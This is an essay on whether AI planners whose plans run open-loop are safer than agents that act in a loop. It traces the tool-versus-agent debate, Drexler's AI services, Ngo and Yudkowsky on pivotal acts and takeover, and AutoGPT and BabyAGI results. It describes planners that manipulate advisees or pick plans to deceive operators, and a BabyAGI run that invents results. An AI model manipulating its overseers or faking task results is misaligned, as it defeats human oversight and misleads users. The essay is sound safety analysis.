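# Open-loop execution of AI-generated plans compared with acting agents

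## Plans, executors and feedback

An AI system that can work out how to reach a goal can write a complete plan for something else (a script, a robot controller, a person) to carry out step by step. It can also act for itself, taking a step and observing the result before choosing the next one. Engineers call execution closed-loop when information about the results goes back to whatever chooses the actions, and open-loop when it does not. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because it heats for two minutes whatever happens to the bread, while an oven with a thermostat is closed-loop because it adjusts its heating to the temperature it measures.

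The difference matters to people who worry about advanced AI because many of the outcomes they fear involve an agent, roughly a system that pursues a goal through its own actions and adjusts when it meets obstacles. A planner that never acts might provide most of the benefits of such a system with much less of the danger. Critics reply that the difference is small, since a few lines of code that feed each result back to the planner seem to turn it into an agent.

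### Terms

The planner searches for and writes a plan, and the executor is whatever carries it out. Nau (2025), in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, describes planning as prediction plus search. The planner uses a model to predict the state s′ = γ(s, a) that should follow from taking action a in state s, and it searches these predicted states for a route to the goal. In the traditional view of AI planning, carrying out an action is "just execution". Nau thinks this view is sometimes fine. In the warehouses of Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon Robotics, mobile robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor to a shelving unit, lift it and bring it to a worker. Little goes wrong because engineers built the warehouses to make actions predictable. Where actions are less predictable, planning and acting have to alternate.

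A fixed plan is a list of steps that the planner chooses before execution, with no branches or revisions. A conditional plan is also chosen in advance, but its later steps depend on what the executor observes. A policy is a function π that maps every history of observations h to the next action, π(h). A conditional plan that covers every possible history is therefore a policy. A fixed plan is a degenerate policy, because its π depends only on the number of steps already taken.

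In open-loop execution, observations made after the start don't change later steps. In closed-loop execution they do, either through branches the planner wrote beforehand or through replanning (calling the planner again during execution with new observations). Which label applies depends on the level of description, because a plan can run open-loop from step to step while each step contains a closed loop. For example, a program that copies a file across a network resends any lost data, even when the copy is one step in an open-loop plan. Nau describes a service robot whose single step "open door" expands into identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it and pulling, with monitoring throughout.

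### Moving a database over a weekend

Suppose a company asks an AI to move its customer database to a new server between Friday night and Monday morning. The move has seven steps: stop the web shop from writing to the old database, export the data, copy the export to the new server, load it there, compare the two databases, point the shop at the new server, and switch the shop back on. The new disk may fill up halfway through the load, for example, or a forgotten reporting job may keep adding rows to the old database after the export.

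The simplest arrangement is a *fixed script*. The AI writes seven commands on Friday afternoon and a scheduler runs them in order. If the disk fills during the load, the scheduler still points the shop at the new server, and customers find half their orders missing on Monday. The comparison runs too, but nothing reads its result. Most administrators would add a line that stops the script at the first error. That line is technically a branch, so it makes the execution closed-loop in a minimal sense.

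A *script with branches* goes further. If the two copies differ, it loads the data again; if they still differ, it points the shop back at the old server and emails the administrator. The AI chose all of these steps on Friday. Because of the forgotten reporting job, the copies still differ after the second load, so the script fails without doing any harm and the company uses its old server on Monday.

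A *script with a call-back step* changes one line. If the copies still differ, the executor sends the logs to the planner and runs whatever commands come back. The planner can now work out from the logs that a reporting job is to blame and write a few commands to stop the job and repeat the export. On most weekends this script behaves exactly like the one with branches, but if it calls the planner, the executor runs commands that had not been written when the script was approved.

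In an *agent loop*, a program gives a model the goal and access to both servers instead of having it write a script. The program asks the model for the next command, runs it, returns the output, and repeats until the model reports that the job is done. The model may write a plan for its own use but doesn't have to follow it. It might look around and find the reporting job on Friday evening, but it might also free up disk space by deleting something that nobody had thought to protect.

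All four arrangements could use the same model. They differ in how much the model has seen when it makes each choice, and in whether anyone could read that choice before it is carried out.

### Tools and agents

Whether a planner could stand in for an agent became a public dispute in 2012 through Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his complaints, reproduced in the discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected a distinction between "tool" AI and "agent" AI.

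He described the distinction as two programs with the same first step. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then displays the result in a form the user can follow, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. The agent's second step is to execute A.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. In an earlier email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched the general version in a few lines of pseudocode (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program runs through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, keeps the best, and ends with a command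 to report that action. Changing only the last line would make it an agent. Karnofsky claimed that programmers can write the reporting version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and that nearly all existing software allowed this.

Karnofsky varied whether a person stands between the calculation and the action, which is slightly different from the contrast between open and closed loops. As written, his agent computes A once from fixed data and executes it, so if A is a long list of steps, the agent runs open-loop. Meanwhile, a driver who misses a turn and requests a new route has made Google Maps part of a closed loop. The fixed script doesn't fit neatly into either of his two categories, because the AI only produces a text, as a tool does, but a machine runs that text with nobody deciding at each step whether to go on. The script resembles a tool's output if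 an administrator reads it closely on Friday, but if she starts it unread, little remains of the human check that made tools appealing.

Karnofsky expected people to hand over some checks of this kind. He answered the objection that a tool would have to go out and gather data by saying that it takes its data, D, as fixed and can recommend what else to collect. He added that its operators could drop human review of particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described doing the same in his daily work. He first builds something that answers a question, and when it answers reliably he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He made many errors before he learned to do this without making a mess, and he still ran into surprises.

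Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, thought the proposal hid most of the difficulty. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he renamed the design a "planning Oracle" and argued that it would resemble an agent far more on the inside than on the outside, since both need a predictive model of the world and a way to search for good actions. Even the reporting step is hard, because a chess computer's reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions, which a person could not check however it was displayed. He did not estimate how much safety comes from routing plans through a human, and wrote that he had thought about this a good deal without managing to say it precisely.

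Karnofsky (2016) later put less weight on the distinction. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. He had also noticed that AI researchers were not making his argument. He still saw some potential in tool AI, and these doubts concern whether anyone will build a good one, which leaves open whether it would be safer.

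### Planning as a bounded service

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) contains the most developed proposal for getting general capability without a general agent. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Together, these systems would cover everything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing further services. The collection can include agents, but the scheme doesn't require one overall agent to run it.

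Drexler's example of planning in this scheme is engineering design. One component talks with the client, another turns the conversation into formal specifications, and a third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the client's objectives. Other systems and people screen the designs before anyone builds them. None of these components has the task of improving itself or of steering the world as a whole towards some preferred state. Drexler treats very broad goals, such as curing cancer, the same way. People would divide the research among many systems rather than give the whole task to one, and humans would oversee the work that affects patients or budgets.

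He expects people to keep making the strategic choices, because a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. The need for speed favours direct AI control in missile guidance or financial trading, but high-level strategy usually leaves time to think. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response, because it can include conditional actions to be taken promptly. His example is US nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades and which provides for immediate counterstrikes. In the vocabulary above, this is a conditional plan, with people doing the replanning.

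A planner that only advises might still manipulate the people it advises, and Drexler offers an argument about when it would. Let p be the probability that the client accepts the advice, V the value of the result if the client accepts, and W the value if not. A system optimised for the overall result maximises pV + (1 − p)W, so whenever V exceeds W it gains by raising p, if necessary by hiding costs. A system optimised for V alone gains nothing from persuasion. The argument seems right, but it depends on developers choosing the second objective, and Drexler warns that competition for users may reward advice that is merely appealing. The argument also doesn't show that the plan is good.

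In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler at length, doubted that it would remain viable under competition. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide cleanly into parts. Ngo's example was his own essay, which he could write only by keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising that impression as he went.

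Something also has to combine the services. Ngo worried about an "overseer" trained to assemble them for arbitrary tasks, which would need broad knowledge of the world and would probably have to follow complex plans over long periods. The database move has a small version of this problem. One service can write the script and another can test it, but if a third has to watch the servers on Saturday and decide what to do about the reporting job, it looks a lot like the agent loop. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how well the divided version would perform. Neither had much evidence on that in 2019. Ngo did accept that a superintelligence made of services would be considerably less likely to cause a catastrophe.

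### Agency, capability and safety

Much of this dispute conflates three questions: whether an arrangement is an agent, whether it is less capable than an agent, and whether it is safer.

Whether the system is an agent depends on the definition used (some are formal) and on where one draws the system's boundary. "The system" could mean the fixed script, the AI that wrote it, or both together with the scheduler. The script does not react to anything, but the AI considered many possible futures and picked one when writing it.

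The best-known argument about capability favours agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can match any tool and will beat the tool wherever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when to hold back. He adds that if human review accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can't make the system more than twice as fast. Neither argument gives the size of the advantage on a particular job, and there may be none: if nothing goes wrong over the weekend, the fixed script moves the database as well as the agent loop does.

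Neither open-loop execution nor an agent loop guarantees safety. The fixed script sends customers to a half-loaded database because it has no feedback, and an agent loop would probably have detected the full disk. But an agent loop can also do things that no one foresaw or approved. Even if a planner never acts, whoever controls it can use its plans. Karnofsky conceded this to Tallinn in 2011, when he called his own reporting program "an enormously dangerous entity" and worried that someone might use it to gain control of the world.

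## The argument that a planner plus a for-loop is an agent

Karnofsky's tool and his agent differ only in their last line of code. He found this reassuring, because programmers could always choose the line that reports rather than acts. But such a small difference may also mean that a planner was never much safer than an agent. The extra code can be a for-loop, which repeats an instruction for each item in a list, in this case running each step of the plan.

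Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A planner already searches for actions by predicting their consequences and keeping the ones that score well.
2. Execution adds only a trivial program.
3. A trivial addition can't turn one kind of thing into another.
4. So the planner was already an agent in every respect that matters.

Yudkowsky has defended something close to this, but he granted more to the other side than the third premise allows.

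### The planner for hypothetical situations

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued the point in September 2021, in a series of text conversations moderated by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky believed that whoever first built a very powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. They debated whether any system could be strong enough for that without being lethal itself. Ngo suggested one that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at.

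Yudkowsky questioned whether having a person carry out an AI's plan adds any safety. If a superintelligence designs molecular machines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them from a screen into an email. Ngo answered that the visual cortex recognises objects without steering towards any outcome, and asked why a planning system couldn't select plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path through time to a chosen outcome, so anything that reliably produces good plans is selecting for outcomes. He thought this would be true even of a mindless device, such as a time machine that happened to emit the right instructions.

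Ngo then made the proposal more precise by describing a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that leads from one to the other. If the situation is hypothetical, the plan would achieve the goal if someone in that situation followed it, but the planner isn't directly trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Ngo later wrote that such a system does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, which in this debate means something that chooses its own actions for their results.

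Yudkowsky agreed that the design was coherent and that such a planner might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would produce it. Natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, yet humans mostly pursue other things. Similarly, developers who reward good planning in imaginary cases may get a system whose aims extend beyond those cases. A plan that would kill the operators in an imaginary situation might also kill them in the real one. Anyone could also turn the planner into the dangerous system, without changing its internals, by typing in a description of the actual world.

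Soares, anticipating what other readers would say, put in an objection. The hypothetical planner emits descriptions of plans that would work if executed, whereas the frightening system executes them. Yudkowsky replied that this is in fact a difference. But the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening system, he said, and is therefore liable to be frightening in many of the same ways. (A shell command is an instruction to the operating system, for example to pass the planner's output to a program that runs it.)

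Ngo hoped that training could at least get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design nanomachines. His example of a perfectly safe planner was a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. The program is both safe and useless because no difficult search went into it. Yudkowsky held that the danger depends on how much work it takes to find the plan.

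### Danger in the search itself

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a version of the argument without mentioning an agent. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) paraphrases a conversation in which he imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources and pursuing goals flexibly, because these help with almost any difficult task. Most of those plans acquire resources in ways that are bad for people, because it takes far more information to specify human values than to specify "acquire resources".

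An oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions, still has to pick a plan from this list before anyone acts, and Wentworth argues that picking the plan is the difficult part. An optimistic researcher might ask the oracle for a hundred plans, expecting to find about half of them reasonable and discard the rest. Wentworth replies that the space of plans is exponentially large, that most plans don't work, and that most of those that do are hostile to human values. The researcher could therefore read for a very long time before finding a good plan, even if she could recognise it.

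This reasoning is persuasive for a planner that picks more or less indiscriminately from the workable plans, but real planners don't pick that way. A language model that has learned from human writing starts out heavily biased towards the kinds of plans people make, and developers can bias it further. Raemon considers training the oracle to output only reasonable-seeming plans, but worries that it might then output deceptive ones. That could happen, but counting the plans on Wentworth's list doesn't show how likely it is.

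Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without seizing resources. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. So anyone who uses the argument has to say where on the list it starts to hold, and why curing cancer is one of the dangerous tasks.

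Other commenters tried to explain the difference. One suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Another pointed out that a chess program searches only through positions on a board, where programmers can specify the goal exactly. If a system with a model of the wider world were given the same task, the plans that score well might include injuring the grandmaster before the match. A third thought that a company competing in an established industry has to outwit its rivals, which is similar to outwitting people in general.

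These are good reasons to expect a threshold, but they don't show where it is. Ngo asked why danger shouldn't begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. He mainly wanted to know what the *first* system that could do something valuable would be like. Humans took over the world without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. AI systems might acquire these abilities in the opposite order.

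### Does the planner search by consequences?

Some planners, such as Nau's, certainly do. But a language model asked to move a database might produce the seven commands largely by imitating what thousands of administrators have written about similar jobs. Soares argued, in notes on the 2021 conversation, that this shallow competence fails on hard tasks. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and later trades two apples for four oranges, has wasted an orange. A plan that succeeds at something very difficult has to avoid working against itself, so its steps will look as though a single coherent preference governs them. This is plausible for the tasks Soares had in mind, but has little bearing on a routine server migration.

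Even a planner that does search by consequences may be scoring either of two things. Let x be a candidate plan and U the value of the outcome by the planner's standard. One planner chooses the x that maximises

E[U | someone carries out x],

while another chooses the x that maximises

E[U | the operators see x].

Both planners search by consequences, but only one scores the effect of showing its plan to the operators. That planner treats its output as an action in the world, as an agent does. As with Drexler's advisers, only that planner has a reason to mislead the operators.

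Some people doubt that the distinction between planners and agents would last. They argue that operators will reject plans they dislike and adjust the system, and that after enough rounds it will produce whatever plans win approval. This seems a real danger for planners trained heavily on human approval, but a system can plan without being trained that way.

Chess programs raise a different difficulty. A strong one searches by consequences better than any human, and during a game a loop calls it again after every move. *Chess bots do not have goals* nevertheless argues that it is odd to describe such a program as trying to win. After training it receives no reward for winning. It has no information that the boards it receives come from a single game, it doesn't respond to illegal moves by claiming victory, and it doesn't seek out more games to win. Defenders of the for-loop argument can reply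 that by "trying to win" they mean only that the program steers the board towards checkmate however the opponent plays. That is a fair description, but only of what happens on the board. Strong search in a loop produces something like an agent only within the domain the search models, which is tiny for a chess program.

### Is the extra program trivial?

The phrase "for-loop" covers two quite different programs. One steps through a finished list:

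```
plan = planner(goal, situation)
for step in plan:
    run(step)
```

The other calls the planner again after each step:

```
observed = [situation]
while not finished(goal, observed):
    plan = planner(goal, observed)
    result = run(plan[0])
    observed.append(result)
```

The program that steps through a list calls the planner once, and nothing that happens during execution gets back to it. This is the scheduler running the fixed script over the weekend. The program that calls the planner again runs only the first step of each plan, adds the result to what it has observed, and asks for a new plan. It is close to the agent loop. (Strictly it uses a while-loop, but people who say "planner plus a for-loop" often seem to have something like it in mind.)

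Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks involve two other changes that are easy to confuse with this one. The first is typing in the real situation, which makes the plan apply to the real world but still leaves people to carry it out. The second is sending the finished plan to a shell, which executes it open-loop without people. The planner receives no results in either case.

If the planner's predictions were always right, the distinction between the two programs wouldn't matter much, because a consistent planner called again would return the rest of its old plan. The more often it is wrong, the further the programs diverge. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one critic wrote that the "one-line difference" may be true in the limit, but that the limit is a confusing guide to realistic systems because people have to think while they execute plans as well as before. A commenter under Raemon's post gives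 the example of biological research. To write out a whole research programme in advance, the planner would have to work out what to make of every result the experiments might produce. Waiting for the actual results and thinking only about those takes much less work. So for hard tasks, the program worth worrying about is usually the one that calls the planner again.

That program is also short, as programmers showed in 2023 with AutoGPT, which repeatedly called a language model to pursue a goal. But it needs a planner that can make sense of a half-finished job and a way to turn the state of the world into observations. Getting observations is easy on a server, where commands already return text, but much harder with a robot. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a plan in natural language, carries it out with tools, monitors the results and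 tries to recover from failures, using a snapshot of the surroundings from sensors. According to the paper, the main challenge is keeping the beliefs behind the plan up to date when sensors are noisy, parts of the scene are hidden and events occur that are missing from the domain model, and responding safely to unexpected events "is still rather hard in practice".

The premise that the executor is a trivial program is therefore about right for software but rather weak for robots. It is false when people carry out the plan, though whether they provide much protection depends on how much they understand.

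### Can a trivial addition make a difference in kind?

The length of an edit is a poor measure of how much it changes what a program does. For example, deleting one minus sign from a scoring function can turn a program that minimises losses into one that maximises them.

A comparison in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* helps show what the loop changes. Two programs play noughts and crosses. One uses the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move assuming the opponent also plays as well as possible. The other looks up its move for each position in a giant table. Both make the same moves. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays optimally because it reads the rules before it searches, while the table program loses to almost anybody.

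A fixed plan resembles a small extract from the table, and the planner resembles the minimax program. A system that steps through a finished plan stops searching once execution starts. If it calls the planner again during execution, it can search again and cope with situations that nobody had prepared for. The few lines of code that add these calls matter a good deal, whether or not they make the system different in kind.

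Yudkowsky accepted that Soares's difference was real, but argued that the planner is close to the dangerous system. He compared it to a system that drives red cars very well. Even if it has never driven a blue car, nearly everything it can do with a red one would also work with a blue one, so developers can't expect to get the first ability without nearly getting the second. This argument is stronger than the one about trivial additions because it explains why the planner needs so little added to become dangerous.

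It also makes removing the executor look like only one of several restrictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests reducing the risks of agents by narrowing their knowledge, limiting the scope of their actions, or making sure they can plan only over a short horizon. Removing the executor is an extreme limit on actions, but it doesn't restrict the planner's knowledge or horizon, which the search for a dangerous plan would use.

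### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from the argument: that the planner and the loop together make an agent, that a few changes would turn the planner alone into an agent, and that the planner alone is as dangerous as an agent. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

If the loop steps through a finished list of actions, the planner and loop together select actions for their predicted results and carry them out, which is all that Karnofsky's definition of an agent requires. But they don't respond if the disk fills up partway through, so they fail any definition that requires adjusting to obstacles. The loop shows that, in design space, the planner is a few lines of code away from a machine that carries out plans blindly, but not that the planner could respond sensibly when a job goes wrong midway.

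This reading also gives little support to the claim about danger. Soares argued that any plan able to force a difficult outcome must contain ways of getting back on course. If he's right, such a plan contains branches or calls a planner, so the program running it does more than step through a list of fixed actions. Soares accepted that replanning was the realistic case, and added that a loop in which humans and an AI replan together is still a "plan" in his sense, in so far as it works. This definition is reasonable for discussing what steers the outcome, but it leaves out whether anyone reviews the new steps before they happen, which is most of what a safety engineer would want to know.

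If the loop calls the planner again after each step, the first two conclusions are much more plausible. The combined system keeps working towards its goal and changes course when something goes wrong, so it is reasonable to call it an agent, at least within the domain it models. A planner that accepts descriptions of half-finished jobs needs little change to work this way. Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations, for example, accepts any situation as input. This flexibility kept it detached from the real world, but it also makes the planner easy to put in a loop, because it can plan from the situation after step three as easily as from an imaginary one.

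It still doesn't follow that the planner alone is as dangerous as an agent. A planner outside a loop can't correct a failing plan until somebody asks it to, and somebody has to decide to run what it writes. A thief or a careless operator could add the loop in minutes, which is a good reason to control who can use the planner. But the claim that it is equally dangerous without the loop requires a further premise, that the people who carry out its plans provide no protection, either because they can't recognise a bad plan or because the plan manipulates them.

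### How much protection people provide

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, took an intermediate position when he summarised the debate in November 2021. He agreed that a system which only states plans could cause human extinction, but only if its plans were complicated enough that the people carrying them out didn't realise where they led. Such a system would therefore need to be more intelligent to cause a catastrophe than one that executes its own plans.

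Let A be the level at which an acting system could cause a catastrophe, S the level at which a system that only states plans could do so, and P the level needed for a pivotal act. Shah claims that A < S, and that there is a non-trivial probability that P < S as well. If P < S, a planner at or above P but below S could help people end the danger without being able to cause a catastrophe itself.

Yudkowsky replied that this was no significant improvement if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world when humans carried them out. He granted that a planner could be so weak that carrying out its plans would have no enormous consequences, but said it would then be strategically equivalent to a rock. In these terms, he thought S was no higher than P. He also did not want the argument to depend on the word "agent", which he said he would rather avoid if people were getting stuck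 on it.

Some of the disagreement turned out to be a misunderstanding. Shah had taken "the plan itself is dangerous" to mean that any plan for building nanomachines would be dangerous whoever wrote it, which he thought obviously false. He asked whether Yudkowsky or Soares, if clever enough, could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while leaving the aliens able to correct it. Soares answered that he would be capable of helping them but not motivated to. Yudkowsky said much the same, unless he were offered an enormous bribe. Shah concluded that the danger came from a badly motivated planner, and that Yudkowsky had meant that reading the plans adds no safety, because such a planner would choose one that convinced its readers.

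Soares agreed that a powerful optimiser would mostly solve the problem if it only produced plans for the goals people gave it and left them able to correct it. He thought the hard part was aiming an optimiser at doing this, and that building a system that "only outputs plans" helped with that only very slightly.

The for-loop argument therefore shows only that removing the executor doesn't make a badly aimed planner trustworthy. The claim that S is no higher than P comes from Yudkowsky's view of how much a pivotal act demands. His example was releasing self-replicating nanomachines to melt the world's GPUs (the chips that train AI), and few people could check a plan for that. A company that wants to move its database needs a far less capable planner, and an administrator can read a plan of seven commands. Nobody in the debate had a way to measure A, S or P, and the number of lines of code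 it takes to turn a planner into an agent doesn't help estimate the gap between A and S.

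## AutoGPT and the first looped language models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could write a plan for almost anything, but by itself it only produced text. Within weeks, programmers were trying the loop in practice with two small open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. These called OpenAI's models repeatedly and put each result into the next call, but at first the loop added rather little.

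### One cycle of AutoGPT

A developer using the name Significant Gravitas published AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) as an experiment. The user gives it a role and some goals. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) records one setup, in which the goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. The prompt then lists constraints and commands, such as searching Google, asking a question about a web page, or starting another GPT agent with its own task. One constraint is that the model's short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files immediately.

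The program then repeats the same cycle:

1. It sends GPT-4 the goals, the commands, the recent history and any relevant memories, and asks for the next command. This request comes last because the material before it can distract the model from choosing one.
2. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own reasoning, and a single command.
3. The user approves the command, approves several in advance, types a comment, or quits.
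4. The program runs the command and adds the output, or the error message, to the history. It also stores the reply, the result and any comment in memory, and then calls GPT-4 again.

The reply contains a plan, but GPT-4 is asked for only one command per call, as Grootendorst explains in a walkthrough of the program. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) gives an example from a simulated web shop, where GPT-4 had to buy a pink two-pack of hair towels for under $20. Once it had the search results, it planned to click on a matching item, review the details and buy it. The program ran only the click. The next call would include the product page, so if the towels were the wrong colour, GPT-4 could go back and pick others. AutoGPT is therefore nearly the same as the for-loop argument's program that calls the planner again after every step.

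By default, a person approved each command individually, usually before the model had chosen the next one. Users could turn off this approval step with "continuous mode", but the *Auto-GPT* README (the instructions that come with the code) advised against it because the program might run forever "or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

### One cycle of BabyAGI

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, wrote BabyAGI. He told Fortune (2023) that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and thought he might automate the whole process, creating a company run by GPT-4. The program he put on GitHub was much more modest. He writes in the README of *babyagi* that it has 140 lines, 105 of them code, and that he doesn't mean to imply it is artificial general intelligence.

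BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks. It takes the first task off the list, sends it to the model along with the overall objective and some earlier results, and stores the answer in a searchable database. It then calls the model twice more, once to propose new tasks based on the answer and once to reorder the list, and repeats the process with the new first task.

BabyAGI can rewrite its task list after every task, but the press sometimes missed this. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* describes a program that plans a whole sequence at once and then acts on it, which would amount to running a fixed plan in a for-loop.

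A sample run in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* shows this happening. The guide reimplements the program using LangChain, a library for building software around language models. The objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco, and the first task was to make a to-do list. The resulting list had five tasks, with writing the report third. After the program gathered the expected temperatures, the list grew to nine tasks, including research into historical weather patterns, and writing the report moved to eighth. The prompt for ordering the list forbids removing tasks, which probably made this worse. The run stopped after three tasks, the limit its programmer had set, without producing a report.

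The temperatures were also invented, since this version has no access to weather data. The guide describes BabyAGI as a program that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". The model first forecast 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit and, one task later, 60 to 70. The loop is closed in form, since each result changes the tasks that follow, but the results come from the model and not from real weather observations. Nakajima's original also got each result by asking the model for it, although users later connected the program to online tools. AutoGPT could search the web and read pages from its first release, so its loop brought in outside information.

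### How well they worked

AutoGPT's developers listed among its limitations that it might not perform well in complex business scenarios, and they asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, tested it on 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but take several steps to answer. One of the hardest asks the reader to find a NASA photograph of two astronauts, work out which astronaut group the smaller-looking one belonged to, and name the member of that group who spent the least time in space. The questions come in three levels of difficulty, and the scores give the share answered correctly:

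| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT did somewhat better than plain GPT-4 on Level 1, the easiest questions, but on Level 2 it got only about one question right out of 245, while plain GPT-4 got about six. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model with no loop around it, did nearly as well as AutoGPT on Level 1 and much better on Level 2. AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes on average to answer a Level 1 question, compared with about 11 seconds for plain GPT-4 and 6.8 minutes for a person.

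These scores don't show that feedback was useless, because GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) could also react to what it found. When asked what James Bond hides under at the end of *Goldfinger*, it first searched for an object and then, after reading a page, for a parachute. The main difference was that the researchers chose GPT-4's tools for each question, whereas AutoGPT chose its own. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were partly to blame for its results, so it may simply have been a poor wrapper around the model.

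Yang and colleagues provide a better test of how much the model matters, because they put different models in the same AutoGPT-style wrapper. In the simulated shop, a run succeeded only if the product, its attributes, its options and its price all matched the request. GPT-4 succeeded in 24% of 50 attempts, Anthropic's Claude in 14% and GPT-3.5 in 12%. Vicuna, an open model, scored zero because it couldn't reply in the format the program required. A rule that always bought the first search result succeeded 6% of the time.

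The gap was larger in ALFWorld, a set of text-based games about household chores. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5% of 134 games, Claude in 8.2%, GPT-3.5 in 7.5% and Vicuna in none. An instruction such as "heat the mug and put the mug on the countertop" leaves out the steps for heating the mug, and Claude and GPT-3.5 had trouble filling in such steps. All of the models received feedback after every action, but the weaker ones rarely used it well enough to succeed.

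Yang and colleagues then added suggestions from an agent supplied with ALFWorld, which had learned to play these games by imitating expert demonstrations. This agent often repeated useless moves, and in one game it kept going to the same cabinet. GPT-3.5 often followed its repetitive advice, and its success rate fell to 3.0%. GPT-4 could usually recognise and ignore bad suggestions, and its rate rose slightly, to 51.5%.

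Results also depended on the prompt. Yang and colleagues got poor results when the prompt only described the available commands, and much better ones when they added one to three examples. *AutoGen* (2023), which describes a rival framework, reports difficulty getting AutoGPT to follow the instructions for a set of browser tasks at all.

### The same loop with later models

AutoGPT became very popular. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records about 178,000 stars for it on GitHub, where users star projects they like. The project now offers tools for building and running agents, and the loop it popularised has become a common way to define an agent. Willison (2025), a programmer who collects definitions of agents, describes them as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He quotes a nearly identical definition from Anthropic in June 2025, "LLMs autonomously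 using tools in a loop", and reports that Solomon Hykes preferred "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop". None of these definitions requires a plan written in advance.

Loops of this kind now do useful work. In June 2025, Willison asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix how his blog's posts appeared in social media previews. Codex worked for a little over four minutes, edited two templates, and added a test, which passed.

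*Eliza* (2025) lists average scores across all GAIA levels of 5% for AutoGPT and 4% for GPT-4 alone. In tests for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public validation questions. Those tests used a newer wrapper, so the improvement wasn't due to the model alone. But the much smaller model o4-mini scored 58.2% in the same wrapper, so by 2025 even a cheap model could make good use of a loop.

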